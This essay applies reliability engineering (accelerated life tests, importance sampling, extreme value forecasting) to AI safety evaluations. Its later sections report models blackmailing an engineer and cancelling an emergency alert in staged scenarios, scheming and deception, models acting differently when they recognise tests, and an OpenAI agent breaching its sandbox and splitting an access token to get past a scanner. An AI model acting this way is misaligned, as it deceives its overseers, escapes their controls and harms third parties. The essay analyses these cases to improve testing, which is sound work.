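Some software deteriorates as it runs, which Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova describe as "software aging" in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*. A common cause is a memory leak, where a program keeps taking memory from the computer and fails to give it back. If 8,000 megabytes are free and the program leaks 10 an hour, the computer will run out of memory after 800 hours, or about a month. Restarting the program frees the leaked memory, so an operator who restarts it every week may never see the failure.

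Life tests can be used to study software aging because a program has a life that begins at its last restart. Matias and Trivedi (2011), in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*, state that an accelerated test assumes some load shortens the system's life. Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, adapted the hardware method to a real web server. They obtained the failures in a seventh of the usual time and used them to estimate the distribution of lifetimes.

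They also collected failure times from the same server without acceleration, a check that makers of long-lived hardware seldom have time to run. The mean time to failure in this unaccelerated test fell inside the 90 per cent confidence interval from the accelerated test. This supports the method, though a mean is easier to predict than early failures, and a factor of seven is a short extrapolation by chip makers' standards.

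Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2011), in *Injecting memory leaks to accelerate software failures*, simulated an online bookshop and used the rate of memory consumption as the accelerating variable. They fitted an inverse power law with lognormal lifetimes, a kind of model engineers also use for electrical insulation. If the leak alone determines when the program fails, the exponent should be close to 1, because a leak ten times as fast fills the memory in a tenth of the time. The law could still fail at use conditions. For example, a server that recovers a little memory every night might run indefinitely with a slow leak but crash within hours with a fast one.

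Testers can also measure a system's gradual degradation instead of waiting for it to crash. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010) did this in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, using the same approach as the LED analysts who measured fading light.

### Making rare situations common

For software that does not age, testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then correcting for the choice. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight:

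weight = chance of the input in use ÷ chance of the input in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a shop's customer-service program has trouble when a customer changes address in the middle of a refund, which happens in 1 of 10,000 sessions. The tester includes this situation in 500 of 1,000 tests, and 10 of those 500 fail while none of the others do. Each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The ten weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives a failure rate of 2 in a million sessions. It would take about five million ordinary sessions to produce ten such failures, so the test was 5,000 times as fast.

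The factor of 5,000 comes from arithmetic rather than a physical law, but it is only as accurate as the figure of 1 in 10,000. If customers change address during a refund in 1 of 1,000 sessions, the true rate is 20 in a million and the estimate is ten times too low. The test would not reveal the error, because the same ten tests would have failed either way.

The estimate excludes failures in situations that the tester leaves out. Suppose the program also fails half the time when a customer pays in two currencies, which happens in 1 of 100,000 sessions. That adds 5 failures per million sessions, more than the whole estimate, but a test without such customers would miss these failures. The method gives the right answer on average only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

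None of the 500 ordinary sessions in the example failed, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that ordinary sessions fail less than about 0.6 per cent of the time. A single failure among them would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate from 2 in a million to about 2 in a thousand. The estimate of 2 in a million therefore describes the refund problem, not the whole program.

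### Automated vehicles

Engineers have used importance sampling to test automated vehicles because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies it to cases where another driver changes lanes in front of the vehicle. The engineers started with statistics on how people change lanes and altered them to make risky manoeuvres more common. They tested the vehicle in this altered traffic, then corrected for the alteration to estimate how it would perform in real traffic.

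They had tuned the alteration by hand in earlier work. In 2016 they automated the search with the cross-entropy method, in which they ran some tests, identified the ones that went badly, shifted the next round towards similar conditions and repeated the process. Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that simulated drivers, trained by machine learning to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They tried this on test tracks with a real car that responded to simulated traffic.

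The weights correct for how often a situation occurs, but not for mistakes in the simulation, however large the factor is. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Fremont and colleagues between simulated tests and the same tests on a track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track. The simulation therefore produced some false failures and missed some real ones.

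Recent work also speeds up testing for faults inside the vehicle. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes a simulation that injects errors into the software that combines camera, radar and laser measurements. The simulation records each error's type, time and module so that the researchers can study how an error in one module leads to errors in others. They propose taking the injection rates from real-world tests, which is sensible because any conversion back to normal driving would depend on those rates.

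### Rare answers from language models

Unlike a payroll program, a language model usually generates text partly at random. The same question may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once, so repeating an input can reveal behavior that earlier runs missed.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

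To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal calculations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

chance that the original model gives this answer ÷ chance that the unsafe version gives it

A model calculates the probability of every word it writes, so the researchers could compute this ratio exactly for each answer. An engineer who tests parts in an oven cannot measure how much less likely a given crack would have been at 20 °C.

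The weighted estimates agreed with direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answers, so it did not test the estimates for much rarer ones. One estimate, 5 in a trillion, could not be confirmed by any feasible amount of direct sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and relies on another program to judge which answers are harmful.

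Another model then reworded each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst rewording. A tester who knows how often users ask about a subject may still have the wrong weights, because the risk depends on the wording.

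Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about coloured balls, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. They used the cross-entropy method to find such inputs and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling, though only 3.7 times fewer in another case. They reported results only where they saw enough failures for a reliable estimate, which leaves out the rarest failures.

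*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero. A developer could wrongly conclude from that estimate that the system is safe.

Another approach estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model's replies exceed some very high length limit. The tester runs some prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest replies, generates similar prompts whose replies are at least as long, and again keeps the top tenth. If half the prompts exceed the limit after three such rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet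 4.6, with as few as 200 runs.

Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by using a second model's vocabulary to convert random numbers into text, so the prompts are not what customers type. The estimated rates changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts. They therefore present the rates as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

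### Forecasting beyond the number of queries tested

Weights can correct for a test that includes too many dangerous inputs, but a small test may not include the most dangerous input at all. A developer may test a thousand queries before release, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how bad the worst query will be in a set much larger than the one tested. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the models they tested.

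The method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour in question. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Measuring this probability serves the same purpose as measuring the light output of an LED that has not yet failed, because each query gives a number instead of just a pass.

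The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the far end of this plot is close to a straight line:

log(fraction of queries scoring higher) = a × score + b

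The method fits a and b to the ten points and extends the line. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, it uses the line to estimate the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, then converts that score back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in a thousand has a probability above 1 in 10,000. These are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase:

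| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Extrapolation |

Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast probability below 100 per cent. A straight line through the exponents would go from −6 and −4 to −2 and then 0, so it would predict certain failure at 100,000 queries and a probability above 100 per cent beyond that.

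The forecast is also sensitive to the few highest scores. If the worst query in the test had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which queries are in the evaluation set.

They also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

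### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 requests. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these and compared the results with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, a response counted as harmful if the tested model gave one particular sentence, because the researchers could calculate that sentence's probability without sampling.

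The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the ten worst, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, since they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

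One particular sentence poorly represents all the ways of giving dangerous instructions, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word for the substance. The average error was then only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of computation, however, and Angell and colleagues offer their weighted estimates as a way to obtain the probabilities needed for the forecast with less.

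Jones and colleagues also tested how models behave without malicious users. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a developer might give a model that advises on health or sales, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a bad one, such as seeking more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended work.

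The longest extrapolation in these tests was about a thousandfold. The researchers think the method could reach billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and ten points at the edge of a small test are weak evidence that the line stays straight that far.

The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they estimated that changes in users' conversations from the older model to the new one would on their own have put the predictions off by a factor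 of no more than about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, mainly because the test reproduced the working environment imperfectly.

A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the errors in the tail forecasts, so past conversations seem a reasonable source of weights for ordinary use. The evidence is weaker for deliberate attacks. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their queries to the model, and an attacker who finds a wording that works will repeat it, which could make a one-in-a-million query common within a day.

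### Stress with no known acceleration factor

Statisticians have also proposed tests that put AI systems under greater stress than normal use. Hong and colleagues suggest testing face recognition on identical twins, adding noise to the input, using conditions beyond the training data, and injecting errors. They write that the key step is to model the acceleration factor and link the results to normal use. The 2024 review *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* lists similar proposals.

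Importance sampling can provide that link for twins, because twins also appear in normal use and a tester can find out how often. It cannot do so for noise stronger than any real camera produces, because such inputs have a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimate. To use those results, the tester would need a law that relates failures to the noise level. This law would serve the same purpose as the Arrhenius model, but without a theory of reaction rates to support it.

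Injecting errors can speed up different failures by different factors. Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses other programs to carry out tasks, makes two calls to a database in each task. One call in 1,000 times out in normal use, and the tester makes one in five time out. A failure that needs one particular call to time out becomes 200 times as common, but a failure that needs both to time out becomes 40,000 times as common. The test would then produce many double-timeout failures that users rarely meet, much as a hot oven speeds up mechanisms with a high activation energy more than others. Weighting each test according to which calls timed out corrects for this, provided that timeouts in normal use are independent. If one overloaded server causes both timeouts, double-timeout failures are far more common in use than the weights imply.

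Pan and colleagues set a more modest goal for stress tests of agents. They recommend exposing agents to corrupted memory, misleading web pages, forbidden targets and injected crashes to see how performance declines and to check that the system detects, contains and recovers from the fault. This is closer to HALT than to a life prediction. They would still test under representative conditions first, and they want testers to repeat the affected tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

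To convert any such result into a rate, a tester needs to know how much the system is used, in miles, hours of work or calls to other programs. Published accounts of AI incidents seldom give this, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes of failure rather than to calculate rates.

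## Extrapolating from AI evaluations to open-ended deployment

An AI evaluation tests a system under conditions the tester chooses, usually before release. In deployment, real people use the system for real tasks. A developer who releases a model because it did well in evaluations is extrapolating from evaluation to deployment, as a chip maker extrapolates from tests at 125 °C to use at 55 °C. The developer's conclusion depends on versions of the same five premises.

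| Premise | What it requires of an AI evaluation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The constants are right | A known relation between pressure in the test and failures in use | Few people have measured one |
| The law holds down to use conditions | The same relation for ordinary requests as for hard ones | Hard prompts predict ordinary behaviour poorly |
| Failures under stress also occur in service | Misbehaviour that does not depend on an artificial scenario | Testers often leave the model few options |
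| No service failure stays hidden | The same behaviour in the test as elsewhere, over the same length of task | Models can recognise tests, and tests are short |
| Tested units and conditions match real ones | The same model, instructions, tools and users | All of these keep changing |

Reliability statisticians have drawn the comparison themselves. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* offered an early version in its stress tests, and Pan and colleagues have since considered what each established engineering method would mean for an AI system. Repair, for example, becomes retraining or tighter permissions. Most recent tests of AI agents use simulated tasks or faults planted by the researchers, and Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm the failure mechanisms before anyone estimates failure rates from such tests.

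### Pressure in the test and failures in use

The first two premises need a law that links pressure in a test to failures in ordinary use, as the Arrhenius model links temperature to product life. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes its approach directly from highly accelerated stress tests of electronics. It puts the same question to a model many times and raises the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

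For a single word, this setting does follow an exact law. The model gives each candidate word a score, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to

exp(score ÷ temperature)

The odds of one word against another are therefore exp(−gap ÷ temperature), where the gap is the difference between their scores. This has the form of the Arrhenius model, with the gap in place of the activation energy. Suppose at a temperature of 1.0 one harmful word has odds of 1 in 100 against the model's preferred word, and another has odds of 1 in 10,000. At 0.5, the odds fall to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. The acceleration factor is 100 for the first word and 10,000 for the second, so testing at a higher temperature exaggerates rare failures most.

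A whole answer has no single gap in scores, because each word changes the scores of the next and a model can phrase a harmful answer in countless ways. Broadwater does not try to convert results from one temperature to another. The study compares a conventional test, which collects three answers to each of about 90 prompts at a temperature of 0, with repeated sampling at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models that performed similarly on the conventional test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater used a temperature of 1.0 only for calibration and kept the comparison at 0.8 or below, which is closer to common use, much as engineers test most of their units at low stress. The study also counts gibberish as a failure, and a high temperature can produce gibberish that users would seldom see at normal settings. Any estimate for ordinary use has to exclude those failures.

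If repeated attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure can be calculated from the failure rate per attempt. A model that fails in 2 per cent of attempts will fail at least once in 18 per cent of runs of ten attempts and 87 per cent of runs of a hundred. Broadwater warns that repeated answers may be correlated, which would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. The independence assumption is much worse for an agent that learns from each failed attempt, because its chance of getting past an obstacle may be close to zero at first and high after an hour.

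More reasoning is another kind of pressure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models scored well by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it as intended. The rate rose slightly with the amount of reasoning, but the size of the effect differed substantially between models. A constant measured on one model would therefore be a poor estimate for another.

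The most direct evidence on how well hard tests predict ordinary use comes from OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with a new model. *Predicting LLM safety before release*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, compares this method with a set of deliberately challenging prompts. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI tracked only 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so these percentages come from a small number of comparisons. Still, an acceleration factor cannot be based on a test that does not predict whether a failure will become more or less common.

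An improvement measured in tests can also be smaller in ordinary use. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to follow written rules against scheming, which means appearing to follow human intentions while secretly pursuing something else. Across 26 kinds of test, the share of cases in which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, a factor of about 30. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a factor of 2.2. Applying the factor of 30 to these conversations would have predicted a rate of about 1 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and are not directly comparable.

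### Scenarios built to make a model misbehave

The third premise, that failures under stress also occur in service, is at issue in a well-known experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025 as "Agentic Misalignment". *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the basic design, which was first used to test Claude Opus 4. The researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions and left it two real options: accept replacement or blackmail the engineer.

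Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. VentureBeat reported rates of 65 to 96 per cent among leading models. In a more extreme version of the test, most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

The researchers said that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer subtler alternatives. They called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived". To turn 96 per cent into a rate of blackmail in use, we would also need to know how often a real assistant finds itself in such a position, and how often it would resort to blackmail there if it could also complain, ask for help or do nothing. Importance sampling could correct for the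 first if somebody measured it, but not for the second, because the test removed those options.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises a broader objection by comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. In many scheming experiments, researchers give a model one goal, hint at another and report its choice as a sign of hidden motives. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that the model may simply be following conflicting instructions. They propose a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts in the same way, the original experiment was alarming only because of its scenario.

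In engineering terms, the blackmail message is a failure mode, and the dispute is about its mechanism. If the model writes the message because it is playing a part in an obvious drama, the failure may be like that of the plastic clip that melts at 120 °C but never fails in service. If the message results from a general tendency to pursue a goal past an obstacle, the same tendency could cause other failures in ordinary work. The published rates cannot be used to tell which mechanism is responsible, because they come only from extreme scenarios. Researchers could relax the scenario in steps, as engineers do with temperature, first adding an honest alternative and then removing the threat of replacement, and record the blackmail rate at each step.

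Anthropic's researchers gave two responses to the criticism that the test was contrived. They argued that similar behaviour in models from different companies suggests a general cause rather than a quirk of one developer's training. They also pointed out that companies are starting to give agents specific goals and access to large amounts of information, which brings real use closer to the test. The similar results across companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because every model was tested on the same scenario, and a flaw in it would affect all of them.

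Events in 2026 strengthened the argument from real use. Pan and colleagues cite several cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped containment, or used network access left open to them, and affected real systems. Anthropic reported three such incidents of its own. In July, OpenAI agents in one of these evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These incidents show that agents will cross real boundaries without a scripted scenario, but they do not validate the blackmail rates. Pan and colleagues note that the testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards, so the conditions were still harsher than normal use. The agents nevertheless had real effects on other people's systems, which does not happen when a circuit board is tested in an oven.

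### Models that recognise a test

The fourth premise fails in hardware when one failure hides another, or when the laboratory leaves out a cause, as it did with the cracked backsheets. In AI systems, failures can also stay hidden because the system responds differently to a test than to real use. Heat, moisture and load determine how fast a glued joint ages, so an oven at 85 °C affects it just as a roof at 85 °C would if everything else were equal. But the text used to test a language model often contains signs of its purpose, such as an invented company or an exam-style question. Those signs are part of the input, so they can change the output even when the task is the same as one in real use.

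Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real conversations "evaluation awareness." Summerfield and colleagues object to the term because a program can sort transcripts into these two groups without applying the distinction to its own situation. They point out that an image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

AI models can distinguish evaluation transcripts from real ones much better than chance. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in their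 respective families, so models' ability to recognize evaluations will probably become a bigger problem.

To test whether models act on the distinction, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted such remarks. These remarks also became more frequent after the training against scheming, which could explain part of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, and found that adding a sentence describing the prompt as part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all models.

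These interventions establish cause and effect, but telling a model it is being tested may also act as an instruction to behave well. Studies of models' unprompted remarks give weaker and less consistent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) cites one finding that such remarks have little effect on behaviour and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

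*SayDo* (November 2026) studied models that control robots. On hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the reasoning, models mentioned that they might be in a test in 19 per cent of single-reply episodes and 6 per cent of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes with such remarks and 39 per cent of those without. If the remarks caused the whole difference and appeared in a fifth of episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 36 per cent instead of 39. If the model recognised every test and behaved as it did in the episodes with remarks, the measured rate would be 24 per cent. The researchers, however, saw no systematic influence of these remarks on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and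 poured it.

The size of the correction therefore depends on how often models recognise a test without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned testing in fewer than 5 per cent of cases under every condition. These low rates are only partly reassuring. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Part of the signal may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, rather than in purpose.

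The error can also go in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. By contrast, an engineer who finds that a lubricant lasts longer in air than in vacuum can correct for the difference because it always goes the same way. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

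### A model that kept trying

Tests can also miss a failure because they end too soon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it under monitoring. Behaviour soon appeared during this use that none of the existing pre-release evaluations had revealed.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest rules asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its work publicly.

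Earlier models had met the same kind of barrier and given up, so their record of staying inside the sandbox depended partly on their lack of persistence and not only on the sandbox's strength. A test that stopped the new model after half an hour would also have recorded a success, but that result would have been a censored observation, showing only that no breach had occurred in the first 30 minutes.

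In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that scored a task. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when it ran the program. It wrote in its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. Each step could pass a check that looked at one action at a time.

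OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. Of the failures in these accounts, this one most resembles wear, because it becomes more likely the longer a session runs. Testers therefore cannot predict failures in a long session by multiplying its length by the failure rate per minute from short sessions. They would need to test sessions of several lengths, just as engineers test at several temperatures.

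OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no harm only because it timed out.

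OpenAI says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks before the article. The article gives no number of sessions, hours or incidents, so nobody outside the company can say how much evidence that is. The evidence also comes from a single, closely monitored model.

### No fixed conditions of use

Every copy of a released model is identical, so AI testers avoid one difficulty of the fifth premise, which is that the factory may build the product less carefully than the prototype, as GE did with its compressor. But identical copies tend to fail together. If two independent checkers each miss 1 error in 100, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. If the second checker is a copy of the same model, it may miss nearly everything the first one missed. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of the parts of a multi-agent system.

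The product also changes far more often than a chip does. A developer may update the model, its standing instructions or its tools, so Pan and colleagues want the affected tests repeated after each change. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations of them, before counting permissions, stored memories and the documents it can consult. A failure may arise only from the combination of parts. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have broken.

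A chip maker can specify a use temperature of 55 °C and be roughly right for most customers, but users of an AI system add conditions that nobody listed beforehand. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as recounted in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and what happens afterwards, and names narrow tests among its causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a developer may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components it has in deployment. Attackers deliberately look for such gaps. *The Watchtower Imperative* (October 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had fed malicious instructions to working AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025.

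Self-improving systems would make the problem worse, because the product being tested would keep changing. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change that such a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number, a new independent test and a comparison of failure rates before and after. This is sound practice for occasional changes, but it would be hard to keep up if changes came daily and each test took weeks.

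### Replayed conversations and staged release

If nobody can list the conditions of use, a tester can sample them instead, as OpenAI does by replaying conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see the real data, so they could not adjust the method to fit it.

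Replay also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, because the prompts are real requests. Williams and colleagues found that the new model's reasoning mentioned evaluation about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Other developers now use the same comparison to check realism. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that remarks about testing were as common in most of the developer's safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The model sometimes said that the user was trying to trick it, which the developers think may be useful behaviour. Matching rates of remarks are necessary but don't prove that a test is realistic, because what a model says about being tested agrees poorly with what it recognises internally.

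A replayed conversation still contains messages written by another model. Li and colleagues found that models rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained when the researchers removed up to the last nine messages and had another model write new ones. They recommend following OpenAI in using conversations from the same family as the model being tested.

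Sample size is another limit. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to a single model without one serious failure, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.3 per million. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 2,300 failures. The forecasting methods for rare outputs try to estimate lower rates, but they require another extrapolation. Replay also depends on past use resembling future use. It suits a new chatbot that replaces an old one, but nobody had past conversations with a model that works alone for days, because no such model had been in service.

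Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chat collections could replace them, since handwritten prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its method can work elsewhere. Independent evaluators would also benefit if it does, because they now depend on developers for this kind of evidence.

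Staged release gives access to a few people first and expands it if nothing serious goes wrong. It resembles the study of the first aircraft bearing cages in service, where six early failures indicated that many more would follow. Staged release can reveal failures that depend on real tools and long sessions, and it limits how many people they affect. However, employees who use their own company's model are not typical customers, and few of them will try to make it cause harm.

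Some failures cannot be undone, even at a small scale. OpenAI closed the public GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. One contestant that built on it was Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model that a third company was testing on the same contest. The worst consequence was that the contest moved faster. But a developer would be just as unable to undo the damage if an agent published a password or deleted a customer's records, so a first stage has to restrict what the agent can do as well as who can use it.

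### Incident records and the study of model internals

Records of AI failures in service would be equivalent to warranty returns if they included how much the system had been used. Pan and colleagues want each record to include the amount of use, the version running, its tools and permissions, and what happened afterwards. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9 per cent of small firms, monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, changes in behaviour and misuse.

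Developers can also build tests from real incidents. OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in use. Like HALT, this helps developers find and fix weaknesses but does not give a failure rate. Once developers have trained a model to pass such a test, its score is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, so they need new tests to measure how safe the model has become.

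Engineers open a failed unit to check whether a test has reproduced a failure that occurs in use. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to examine the calculations inside the model or read its written reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how one team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. The team then adjusted the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

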